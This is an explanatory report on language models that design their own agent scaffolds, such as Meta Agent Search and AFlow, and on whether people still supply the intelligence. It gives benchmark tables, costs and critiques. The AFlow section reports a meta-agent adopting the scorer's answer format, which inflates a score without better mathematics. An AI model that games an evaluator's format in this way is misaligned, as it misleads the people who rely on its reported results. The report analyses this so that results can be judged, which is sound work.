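# AI-designed agent scaffolds and the objection that people supplied the intelligence

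## The objection and the reply

An agent scaffold is the software around a large language model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, what it remembers and in what order its calls run. Many achievements that people credit to AI, from repairing software to winning unfamiliar games, come from a model running inside a scaffold, which engineers have often written for the task. Critics argue that part of the intelligence therefore belongs to the engineers. Since about 2024, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes or revises the scaffold itself. Whether these systems answer the objection depends on what the model designed and what people had fixed before it started.

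Papers from 2026 mostly call a scaffold a "harness". Some writers distinguish the two words, but Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who read the source code of eleven such systems for *Harness Engineering*, treat them as near-synonyms in practice.

### One bug, with and without a scaffold

Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever a user enters 29 February, and someone pastes the bug report into a language model. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces text. It writes a plausible fix, but it guesses at the function names because it has never seen the program's files, and it can't check whether the fix works.

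An engineer writes three small pieces of software. A file viewer returns any file the model requests, a hundred lines at a time. A test runner runs the program's tests and returns the error messages. A retry loop sends each correction to the test runner and, if a test fails, calls the model again with the error attached, up to five times. The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) have not changed, but the model can now fix bugs it would have missed.

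In this example, the model is the trained network. The scaffold is the viewer, the runner, the loop and any written instructions that go with them. The agent is the model and the scaffold together. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) use the words in nearly the same way in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. They say a model alone is not an agent because it lacks tools to act with and memory that lasts from one call to the next.

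The example resembles a real case. SWE-agent, an early system for repairing software, gave its model special commands for moving around a code base, editing it and testing it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites its score of 12.5% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. That score is long out of date, but the survey still concludes that nobody can credit a benchmark score to the weights alone when redesigning the interface changes it. A scaffold can also be very small. Barbaste and colleagues describe Mini-SWE-Agent, which has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, and whose reported scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger.

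How much a scaffold matters varies a lot. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile-app tasks in the coding program OpenCode and 12% in another, Cursor. In a 2026 forum post, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model under several scaffolds. After they allowed for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Their baseline was a single general-purpose scaffold, and a better or worse one would change these figures.

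There is also a theoretical reason to take the scaffold's contribution seriously. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines models that can carry out every step of a scaffolded procedure but may be unable to represent the whole procedure. If so, the retry loop in the example lets the model do something it could not have done unaided.

### What the critics hold

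The smuggled-intelligence objection (this report's term) is that a scaffolded system's success partly shows the intelligence of the people who designed the scaffold. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence for AI, has stated it most plainly. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal, and the score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the foundation declines to score how much "human intelligence" people have put into a system built specially for these games. It expects future general AI to manage new tasks without "task-specific external handholding".

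To make the point, the foundation published a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' recorded moves, a score nobody would credit to a machine. In a more realistic case, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds while looking at three of the public games. The human-written strategy in one of these scaffolds, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that hand-built scaffolds do not carry over to games their builders have not seen. That seems a bit strong, because the game with the 97.1% score is not among the three that the foundation lists as the builders' targets. It is safer to conclude that the scaffolds carry over unevenly.

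Jens Lehmann and Sahar Vahdati, two computer scientists who have built a scaffold for this test, describe the same worry in terms of learning. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), they write that if an engineer must inspect the failures, add tools and rearrange the control flow for each new task, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding, which is "transferred into the system by hand".

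The objection is strongest when the scaffold does the difficult part of the job. In the calendar example, changing the faulty line may be easy and finding it among four thousand files may be hard. If the engineer adds a program that narrows the four thousand files to three, the model's score goes up because the model can now repair faults that the engineer's program locates. A reader of the score will think the model has become better at repairing software in general. The score should fall back when the faults are of a kind the program was not built to find.

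In 2024 people more often asked whether scaffolds would work at all. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2024) asked whether scaffolding and tools could make up for language models' weakness at planning and novel puzzles, and noted that early attempts had been underwhelming. Scaffolds have since worked well enough that the argument has shifted to who deserves the credit.

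One school of thought would reject that question. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking takes place across people, tools and records as well as inside heads. The paper locates an agent's operative intelligence jointly in the model, its memory stores, its tools and its scaffold. This whole system is probably the right unit for predicting what an agent will do. But this view doesn't answer the objection, because critics can accept that the intelligence is spread across the system and still ask who put each part there.

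### Where ARC Prize draws the line

Any test has to run the model inside some software, so a critic of scaffolds needs a rule for which software is acceptable. Under the foundation's strict rule at the launch in March 2026, the official leaderboard gave every model the same short prompt, with no harness and no tools except those a company had already placed behind its public interface. Systems with purpose-built scaffolds went to a separate community leaderboard, whose scores the foundation does not verify by default.

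Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, defended the rule in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said the foundation would put no "special human intelligence" into a harness. It drew its line at the public interface because whatever a company sells to all its customers has to be general enough to serve them. Kamradt admitted that the line had to be drawn somewhere. Techniques can move from the scaffold into the model, as the foundation's own paper shows with step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique wrapped around GPT-3 and was later built by OpenAI into its o1 model.

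In August, OpenAI challenged the rule from the other side, arguing that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The foundation replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair.

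ARC Prize's current policy is to report two scores. It runs models in a Standard harness, a minimal interface that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses, and may also run them in a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the model provider's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. The two scores can differ widely. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model reached 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

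The Next Web published a press version of the objection immediately afterward, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The headline conflates managing memory with supplying strategy. The adapter manages memory and, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies no strategy for the games, so it is very different from a replay of human moves or a hand-written solver. The objection is strongest against scaffolds that contain knowledge of the task, and much weaker against general-purpose code, even when that code adds 37 points to the score.

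Kamradt also predicted that smarter models would need less and less of a harness. The evidence is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects software repair scores for different scaffolds. They range from 23.2% to 38.8% for the older GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The sixfold gap on mobile apps and the GPT-6 Astra result point the other way, since both involve strong models. Gundlach and colleagues think it more likely that scaffolds will stay as important as they are or become more important.

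### The reply

If scaffolds are here to stay, the objection might still lapse because models come to write them. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A scaffold is software, together with some written instructions.
2. Language models write software and instructions.
3. So a language model can write a scaffold, including the one in which it will itself run.
4. When a model writes a scaffold, the design choices in it are the model's and not an engineer's.
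5. So a scaffold need not be a human contribution, and success inside one need not be partly a person's success.

Premises 1 and 2 are hardly in dispute by late 2026. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents already generate parts of their own harness. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra inside PRO-LONG, a human-written harness with a protected space for running code, and the model built its own new set of tools for each game. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a path-finding program, then added rules for combat and later a model of the moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what the game showed.

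Step 3 establishes only that a model can write a scaffold, and a bad scaffold is easy to write. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the models' self-built scaffolds ranged from useless to nearly perfect. Supporters of automated design make a bolder claim, that human designers are now the bottleneck. *ReCreate* (2026) pooled the 184 software issues that one model had solved under at least one of several human-designed scaffolds. The best single scaffold had solved 147 of them, and the paper treats the other 37 as performance that better design could recover. A second run of the same scaffold would probably solve some of those 37, since a model's output varies from run to run and several attempts nearly always beat one. So 37 is best read as an upper limit on the gain from better design that this comparison supports.

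Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that people need not supply the intelligence in a scaffold. An engineer who did write one keeps the credit, but that credit may matter less. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of a physicist supervising a coding agent, proposes that the weight of a contribution "should reflect irreplaceability, not volume". By that standard, an engineer's retry loop counts for little if a model would have written the same one.

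### What people still set up

The critics respond by disputing premise 4. Models seldom design scaffolds unprompted. Instead, people set up a search that produces them.

The calendar engineer from the earlier example would now rather not write the retry loop. The engineer collects fifty old bugs, each with tests that show whether a repair works, and writes a bare scaffold, called the seed, that calls the model once and stops. A second model with its own tools and instructions, the meta-agent, proposes changes to the seed. A scoring program, the evaluator, runs every proposed scaffold on the fifty bugs and counts the repairs. The highest-scoring scaffold goes forward to the next round, and the rounds continue until the money runs out. The model inside the scaffold is frozen throughout, meaning that its weights stay the same while the software around it changes. After thirty rounds, the winning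 scaffold may well contain a retry loop that nobody asked for.

The engineer fixes the search setup before the first round: the tasks, the scoring, the seed, the parts open to editing, the instructions to the meta-agent, the rule for choosing among candidates and the budget. Critics argue that the engineer's intelligence went into this setup. Someone knew that bugs with tests make good practice material and that passing the tests is a fair sign that a bug has been fixed. Lehmann and Vahdati let their models choose any design for playing the games, but they supplied the coding tool, a starting repository with documentation, the practice games and the score. The critics' most general claim is that no search can return more than its designers put in.

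Three different claims tend to get mixed up here:

- The human contribution is removed. Nothing that people fixed helps with solving the task.
- It is moved unchanged. The know-how that used to sit in the scaffold now sits in the setup, and there is as much of it as before.
- It is moved and becomes smaller or more general. People still supply something, but less than a finished scaffold, or something that serves many tasks at once.

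Removing all human input is nearly impossible, because somebody has to choose the tasks. But choosing fifty bugs does not in itself help to fix them, so the claim that human input has been removed is a serious one when it covers only help with the solution. Even then, an evaluator that reports exactly which test failed gives quite a lot of help.

If people's contribution had only moved from the scaffold to the search setup, that would be easy to spot in the calendar case: the seed would already contain the viewer, the runner and the loop, or the instructions would tell the meta-agent to add them. Showing that the contribution shrank is harder, because a setup can be small without being general, and a single line of instruction can be decisive. In the physics case study, the physicist did a small fraction of the work but made all three interventions that the result depended on. Counting the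 lines of a search setup is therefore weak evidence. A better test is to use the same setup, unchanged, on a different kind of task. If people have to rewrite the instructions and the seed each time, they are still doing what Lehmann and Vahdati complained of, but for the search setup instead of the scaffold.

Telling these claims apart in a real system takes answers to five questions.

- Who wrote the seed, and how good was it already? A search that starts from a strong hand-built agent and adds a few points is weak evidence of design ability.
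- Which parts could the meta-agent edit? Permission to reword a prompt is a much narrower thing than permission to rewrite the whole program, and whatever stays locked is a human decision that the search cannot undo.
- What did the instructions tell the meta-agent? They may only describe the file format, or they may list techniques that people already knew to work.
- Who wrote the evaluator, and how much does it report? A bare score conveys less than a full record of each failure. For some tasks, such as software with good tests, an evaluator already exists. For others, writing one is most of the work.
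- Who or what chose among the candidates? "Keep the highest score" is a rule with little knowledge in it. A person who looks through the candidates and picks the promising ones is designing. If that person has also seen the scores on held-out tasks, which should give the search no feedback and serve only to measure its result, the measurement is no longer clean.

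## Meta Agent Search: a model writes new agents as code

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), three researchers at the University of British Columbia, gave the search for scaffolds a general form and a name in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. The paper starts from the history of machine learning, where learned parts have tended to replace hand-built ones. For instance, engineers once wrote the rules that programs used to pick out features in images, until neural networks learned better ones. Hu and colleagues expect learned scaffolds to replace hand-built ones in the same way.

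"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" describes any search for agent scaffolds by three components. The search space is the set of scaffolds that the search can express. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, rewrote only an agent's prompts, so it could not produce a scaffold that called the model in a different order. The search algorithm chooses which candidate to try next, and it has to divide its tries between improving good designs and looking for unfamiliar ones. The evaluation function scores each candidate, most simply by its accuracy on a sample of tasks, though it could also count cost, speed or safety.

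The main proposal in "Automated Design of Agentic Systems" is to search over all Python programs. Python can express any computation, so in principle the search can reach any scaffold. Language models also write Python well, and people can read the result. In practice, a search that tries thirty programs will only find designs that the model is inclined to write. A software engineer reviewing the paper on the blog emptysqua.re also points out that when a scaffold is a graph with numerical weights, a program can calculate which small change should raise the score, but with free-form code the meta-agent has to guess.

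### The search loop

Meta Agent Search is the algorithm that Hu and colleagues built to test the idea. What they call an agent is a short program that makes one or more calls to a frozen model (the worker model) and returns an answer. The search runs like this:

1. People put known designs into the archive, along with their scores.
2. The meta-agent reads the whole archive. It describes an idea for a new agent, names it and writes it as a single Python function called "forward", which takes in a task and returns an answer.
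3. The meta-agent reviews its own proposal twice. In the first round it checks whether the design really differs from those in the archive, looks for bugs, and may start again with another idea. In the second it checks the code against a list of common mistakes that Hu and colleagues wrote.
4. The evaluator runs the new agent on a set of practice tasks. If the code crashes, the meta-agent sees the error message and tries a repair, up to five times.
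5. The agent joins the archive with its score, and the loop starts again from step 2.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores low. Hu and colleagues want weak but unusual designs to stay available, because a later agent may combine them into something better.

The seeds are all published human designs. In chain-of-thought, the worker model reasons step by step before it answers. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times (five here), and the most common answer is used. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own answer. In LLM Debate, several copies of the model with different expert roles argue for two rounds. Quality-Diversity collects deliberately different answers and combines them. Some benchmarks had two more seeds. In one, the model states the relevant principles before answering, and in the other it first picks an expert role.

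In the prompt, Hu and colleagues ask the meta-agent for "interestingly new agents". They address it as an expert who knows the research literature on agents, encourage it to borrow from academic papers, and add "THINK OUTSIDE THE BOX" in capitals. They don't name a technique for it to use. But the prompt also contains the archive, so the meta-agent can read the code of every seed.

### The winning agent on ARC

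ARC, the 2019 forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used only easy puzzles with grids of at most five by five cells, and required each agent to answer with a program that performs the transformation. They supplied one function that runs a program on the example pairs and reports which ones it gets right, and another that applies the program to the test grid.

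The best agent from 25 rounds of search is called "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". The worker model first writes five programs independently. The scaffold runs each one on the example pairs and drops any that solves none. The worker model then comments on each remaining program four times, once as a human reviewer would and once each as an expert on efficiency, readability and simplicity. It revises each program three times using the comments and the test results, and the scaffold keeps a revision if it solves at least one example. Finally, the scaffold ranks the programs by the number of examples they solve and shows the top three to the worker model, which writes the final program.

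Hu and colleagues regard the winning design as a combination of ideas they call stepping stones. An agent that makes several attempts, refines them and combines the best appeared in round 3. Varied feedback followed in round 5, expert reviewers in round 11 and human-like comments in round 12.

The reviewers probably don't help much. As emptysqua.re observes, ARC scores only the output grid, so efficient or readable code earns nothing. The writer there would like to see the agent tested with the experts removed one at a time. The feedback also reaches the worker model as a jumbled list of words, because the published code splits all of it into single words before each revision, removes duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. A comment in the code gives the purpose as avoiding redundancy. If this agent really is better than its rivals, the more likely reason is that it writes several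 programs, tests them on the examples and keeps the ones that pass, which depends on the test function that people supplied.

### Gains over hand-designed agents

In these experiments GPT-4o was the meta-agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 was the worker model. One search cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on the other benchmarks, mostly for running GPT-3.5 on the practice tasks.

On 60 ARC test puzzles, which each agent attempted five times, the winning agent scored 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent, self-consistency. However, the test puzzles were not fully held out. Hu and colleagues scored every agent from the search on them and reported the best one, as they confirmed to Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), who re-tested the method in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. As a rough guide, if 25 agents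 each had a true accuracy of 8% and gave 300 independent answers, the best would score about 11% by luck. Luck could therefore explain around half of the gain on ARC.

The other four benchmarks were DROP (questions about a passage, often requiring counting or arithmetic), MGSM (grade-school math problems in several languages), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Hu and colleagues ran a separate search of 30 rounds for each. They also tried a search that only reworded the prompt and a version of Meta Agent Search that started with an empty archive.

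| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt rewording | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

(Scores are accuracy in percent, except on DROP, which uses a measure with partial credit.)

The gains in reading and math are large, but on MMLU and GPQA they are three or four points, and the margins of error overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest, probably rightly, that GPT-3.5 often lacked the knowledge these two benchmarks require, which a scaffold can't supply without access to outside information.

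The empty-archive column matters most for the objection that people supplied the intelligence. With no seed agents, the search still beat every hand-designed agent on all four benchmarks, and in math it did far better than with seeds. Hu and colleagues guess that the seeds' familiar patterns had narrowed the search. The difference in math could also be luck, since one search can score much higher than another. Either way, people did not need to supply finished designs. Human designs may still have played a part, because GPT-4o's training data presumably covered chain-of-thought and related methods, and the prompt encouraged the model to draw on that literature.

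The most convincing evidence comes from running the agents on tests that weren't used to select them. Hu and colleagues took the three best math agents and ran them unchanged on GSM8K, another set of school math problems. They scored 64.5% to 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On a harder variant they scored 27.6% to 31.2%, against 18.0%. Lucky selection can't produce gaps like these. The advantage faded outside math, where the same agents beat the hand-designed ones by about five points on DROP, roughly tied with them on MMLU, and scored slightly lower on GPQA.

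Moving agents to other models gave more mixed results than the paper's summary suggests. Hu and colleagues took the three agents with the best ARC test scores under GPT-3.5 and ran them with other models, still on ARC. With GPT-4o, the agents scored 30.0% to 37.0%, against 23.0% for the best hand-designed agents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one reached 48.3%, but the other two scored 38.7% and 39.7%, about level with plain Self-Refine at 39.3%. The agent that did best with GPT-3.5 came last of the three on every other model. The search evidently fits agents partly to one model's weaknesses.

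These results are from 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When Jwalapuram and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search on GPQA with GPT-5, scores on the practice questions often peaked early and then fell or leveled off. They attribute the gains to lucky rounds and found that the useful designs were mostly rediscoveries of self-consistency. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 between 12 and 24 hours to build an agent. The agents they built rarely matched the human-engineered baselines.

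### Learning from the archive

Hu and colleagues credit the growing archive with much of the progress. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this by changing what the meta-agent could see. They used the same two models, four benchmarks and 30 rounds, and ran each of three conditions three times. In the first, the meta-agent saw the whole archive, as in the original. In the second, it saw only the seven seeds, so new designs could not build on earlier ones. In the third, it saw the seven best-scoring agents so far. The table gives scores on held-out questions for the agent that scored best during the search.

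| Benchmark | Best seed | Whole archive shown | Only seeds shown | Best seven shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse when it was shown all its earlier agents than when it was shown only the seeds. El and colleagues recommend showing it the best seven, which gave slightly higher scores on the practice questions. On the held-out questions, that advantage over the seeds-only condition disappears on average. Generating thirty separate proposals and choosing among them by score worked about as well as any other approach tested, so there is little sign here that the meta-agent learned from one round to the next.

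That weakens the stepping-stone account but doesn't refute it for ARC, which El and colleagues did not test. They also did only three runs per condition. If the meta-agent learns nothing from earlier rounds, the design knowledge must come from GPT-4o's training, the seeds and the prompt, and the search mainly adds a way to pick the best of many guesses.

El and colleagues also checked whether the agents differ enough to complement one another by comparing which practice questions each got right. The agents tended to succeed on the same questions, and more so when the meta-agent built on the best seven. Together, 90 agents solved 89% to 95% of the math questions, depending on the condition, while the best single agents averaged at most 57%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the agents complement one another, because 90 agents will between them solve many questions that none answers reliably,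 just as 90 people guessing blindly on a multiple-choice exam would together get nearly every question right.

Then there is the price. A search has a fixed cost $C_0$, and the resulting agent costs $C$ per question and answers a share $A$ of them correctly. Over $n$ questions, each correct answer therefore costs

$$\frac{C_0 + nC}{nA}$$

As $n$ grows, the fixed cost of the search is spread over more questions, and the total cost per correct answer approaches $C/A$. The search can pay for itself only if the searched agent's $C/A$ is below that of the best seed. Searched agents make more model calls, so their $C$ is usually higher. In math, for example, the agent from the seeds-only condition was about 1.35 times as accurate as the best seed, so it had to cost less than 1.35 times as much per question, but it did not. El and colleagues found a break-even point on DROP and MMLU, at about 15,000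 questions in the seeds-only condition. On the other two benchmarks, the search would not pay for itself over any number of questions.

This way of counting is slightly biased against the search. It includes the price of the calls but not the cost of wrong answers, so it undervalues accuracy wherever mistakes are expensive. It also sets the fixed cost of the human designs at zero, although researchers had to invent them.

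### What people fixed

Apart from the seeds, the most visible human contribution is a set of helper functions, fewer than 100 lines of code, for calling the worker model and formatting its prompts. Hu and colleagues note that they supplied these for efficiency and that the meta-agent could in theory write them itself. Most of this code contains no strategy for any task, but it makes some designs easier to write than others. The function that calls the worker model has a slot for a role, so the meta-agent can set up a panel of experts by typing a few job titles, and several of the published agents consist largely of such panels. In one of them, specialists in physics, chemistry and biology review each other's answers. The reviewer at emptysqua.re is struck by how closely these designs resemble peer review and committees. Some of that resemblance may come from the role slot and from LLM Debate,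 a seed that already had experts arguing.

Hu and colleagues supplied a good part of a strategy for solving ARC puzzles. They had agents answer with a program, an approach they took from common practice among people working on ARC, and they provided a function that checks a program against the examples.

The meta-agent could rewrite anything inside the "forward" function but nothing outside it, so it could not change its own instructions, a limit that later systems lift. The evaluator returned a score, and the error message if the code crashed, but not which questions the agent got wrong or why. The benchmarks came with answers, so nobody had to invent a way of scoring. People also chose which agent to report, and on ARC they could see the test scores when they chose.

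Hu and colleagues published instructions with their code for using the setup in a new domain. Users have to rewrite the function that evaluates agents, adjust the formatting and update the task description, and they should consider adding more helper functions. For the four question-answering benchmarks, people supplied little more than a new description and a scoring rule, which is far less than a finished scaffold, but ARC needed its own tools. Every task in these experiments was a single question with a known answer, so they don't show how much people would have to add for a job with many steps, like the calendar bug.

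## AFlow: a search over workflows built from supplied parts

Meta Agent Search shows a model finished human designs and lets it write any Python program. *AFLOW* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead starts its search from a single model call with no instructions and supplies ready-made parts for the meta-agent to add. AFlow is a good case for examining the objection that people supplied the intelligence, because every part has a name and a few lines of published code.

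### Nodes, edges and operators

Zhang and colleagues call a scaffold a workflow and describe it as nodes joined by edges. A node is one call to the worker model. Its settings are which model to call, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and the output format. The edges are Python code that determines which call runs next and what text it receives, so a workflow can contain loops and conditions.

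Designing a scaffold then becomes an optimization problem. For a task $T$, the function $G(W,T)$ gives the score of a workflow $W$, such as the share of math problems it gets right. The search looks for

$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in \mathcal{S}} G(W,T)$$

which is the highest-scoring workflow in the search space $\mathcal{S}$. If the search could vary every setting and write any code, $\mathcal{S}$ would be practically endless. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the model, the temperature and the output format, so that only the prompts and the code can change.

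They also supply operators, combinations of nodes and code that a workflow can call with a single line. Ensemble labels several candidate answers A, B, C and so on, and asks the worker model to pick one. Review asks for a critique of an answer, and Revise rewrites the answer in response. Programmer has the worker model write a Python program and then runs it, with up to three attempts if the program fails. Test runs a program against test cases and sends any failure back to the worker model for correction, also up to three times. The simplest operator, Custom, is one model call whose prompt the meta-agent writes.

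### How the tree search works

Programs that play Go use tree search to look ahead. The tree starts from the current position, and each branch leads to the position after one possible move. The whole tree is too big to examine, so Monte Carlo tree search grows only part of it. The program follows the branches that have done best so far, adds one new position, plays the game out from there, and records the result for every position along the path. It gives rarely tried branches a bonus so that one bad result doesn't rule them out permanently.

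In AFlow's tree, each position is a complete workflow and each branch is one edit. AFlow first sets aside 20% of the questions for practice and runs the blank starting workflow on them five times. It keeps the questions on which the score varies most between runs, presumably because a better design can make a difference there. The other 80% are held-out tasks. Each round then goes as follows:

1. AFlow draws a parent at random from the best few workflows so far and the blank one, with better odds for higher scores. Because the blank workflow stays in the draw, any round can be a fresh start.
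2. The meta-agent reads the parent's code and prompts, the edits that earlier rounds tried on this parent and whether each one helped, and a log of wrong answers next to the expected ones. It proposes a single change.
3. The worker model runs the changed workflow five times on the practice questions, and AFlow averages the scores.
4. AFlow stores the edit and its effect with the parent, where the meta-agent will see them if the search comes back to it. The new score enters the list for future draws.

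The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top workflows stop improving. In step 1, the probability of drawing workflow $i$ out of $n$ candidates is

$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_i$ is the workflow's score and $s_{\max}$ is the best score. The first term gives every candidate the same chance, and the second favors high scores. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4, although an appendix swaps the two values.

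AFlow's search is a loose version of Monte Carlo tree search. The standard algorithm, which *FlowScout* (2026) applies to workflows, walks down from the root and counts visits. AFlow does neither, and it passes experience back only to the parent. In practice, it keeps a shortlist of good workflows and edits them. The tree may not add much. *Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of search five times on GSM8K's school math problems. At the smallest budget, the standard algorithm averaged 92.6% and AFlow 91.6%.

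### A math workflow over successive rounds

Zhang and colleagues published the record of one search on MATH, a collection of competition problems from which they took 617 of the hardest. The blank workflow of round 1 solved 48.7% of the practice problems. In round 2 the meta-agent added Programmer, so that the worker model could calculate in Python, and a Custom call to write up the result, which raised the score to 52.4%. In round 3 it added Ensemble to choose among several solutions, and the score rose to 52.8%. If scores are entered in percentage points, the formula gives the round-3 workflow a 45% chance of becoming the next parent after round 3, the round-2 workflow 40% and the blank one 14%. Round 5 built on the round-3 workflow by adding a detailed step-by-step solution to those Ensemble chooses from, and scored 55.1%, the highest in the search.

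Some of these steps are tiny. Round 3, for example, gained two correct answers out of the 595 that the published fractions imply for each workflow (119 problems, five runs each). In two other rounds, the meta-agent made the same change to the round-2 workflow, although the stored experience is meant to discourage such repeats. Those two versions scored 47.2% and 52.4%. It is hard to see much learning from one round to the next, as in El and colleagues' tests of Meta Agent Search.

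In round 2, the meta-agent also told the worker model to put its final answer in a box, apparently the format the scoring program looks for. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because the meta-agent worked out the rule from the feedback. That ability is useful, but someone who saw only the score would probably attribute the whole gain to better mathematics.

### Scores and costs

The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent and GPT-4o-mini as the worker model. The benchmarks were MATH, GSM8K, DROP (a reading test), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several passages), and HumanEval and MBPP (two sets of short programming problems). The table gives scores on held-out questions.

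| Benchmark | One plain call | Best hand-designed method | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |

AFlow came first on all six benchmarks. Its average of 80.3 is 4.3 points above self-consistency, the best hand-designed method overall. The 5.7% improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is the same gap in relative terms. AFlow picks its winner on the practice questions, so lucky selection should inflate these figures less than it did for Meta Agent Search on ARC. Some margins are small, though, and the lead on HumanEval amounts to only four of the 131 test problems.

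Meta Agent Search's scores look suspiciously low, averaging 67.2 against 72.8 for one plain call. The method normally starts with self-consistency in its archive, and returning that seed unchanged would have scored about nine points more. Zhang and colleagues blame the method's growing list of earlier designs, and El and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. A poor run of the rival method would also explain the low scores.

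AFlow's workflows are cheap to run. On HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini with its AFlow workflow scored slightly higher than a plain call to the larger GPT-4o (94.7% against 93.9%) at 8% of the cost. The workflow also cost less than a third as much as self-consistency on the same small model. These figures exclude the cost of the search, which takes 20 rounds of five practice runs each. Later experiments compare AFlow with repeated sampling at a matched budget.

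A workflow's performance also depends on the model that runs it. One that AFlow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 as the worker scored 94.7% on that model but 90.8% on GPT-4o-mini, lower than self-consistency's score.

### What the operators supply

Zhang and colleagues openly describe the operators as "human-designed effort" and explain that the operators help the search because they "encode successful patterns". Most of them come from published work by other researchers.

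The best workflow for MBPP illustrates the objection. The worker model writes three programs, Ensemble picks one, and Test checks it. If the program still fails, a final call tries to fix it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the search reached designs much like AlphaCodium, a human-made workflow for programming, from an empty start. But before the search began, a person had already written the loop inside Test that runs the program, returns the error and asks for a correction. This is the same retry loop as in the calendar example. The meta-agent chose to have three programs written first, ordered the parts, and wrote the prompts for the first and last calls.

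AFlow's biggest leads over the hand-designed methods are also on MBPP (9.8 points) and MATH (5.4), where people had supplied an operator that runs code. None of the hand-designed methods in the comparison runs code, so part of those leads probably comes from the tool. An engineer who added Test to self-consistency might have got much of the same benefit.

Choosing the kit also takes knowledge. Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, reran AFlow's loop with GPT-5.4 as the meta-agent and six operators they chose themselves. They kept all 28,568 working designs from the searches, which covered 26 kinds of logic puzzle. Workflows with a shared document that each model call adds to in turn scored 13.5 points higher than workflows without one (the median over puzzles, on held-out searches). Workflows that began with independent attempts and a single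 merging step scored 4.5 points lower than others. An engineer who left the shared document out of the kit could have lost more than most searches gain. These are correlations, and the shared document costs about twice as much to run. In the meta-agent's favor, the longer and more specific prompts it wrote were associated with a gain of 11.8 points.

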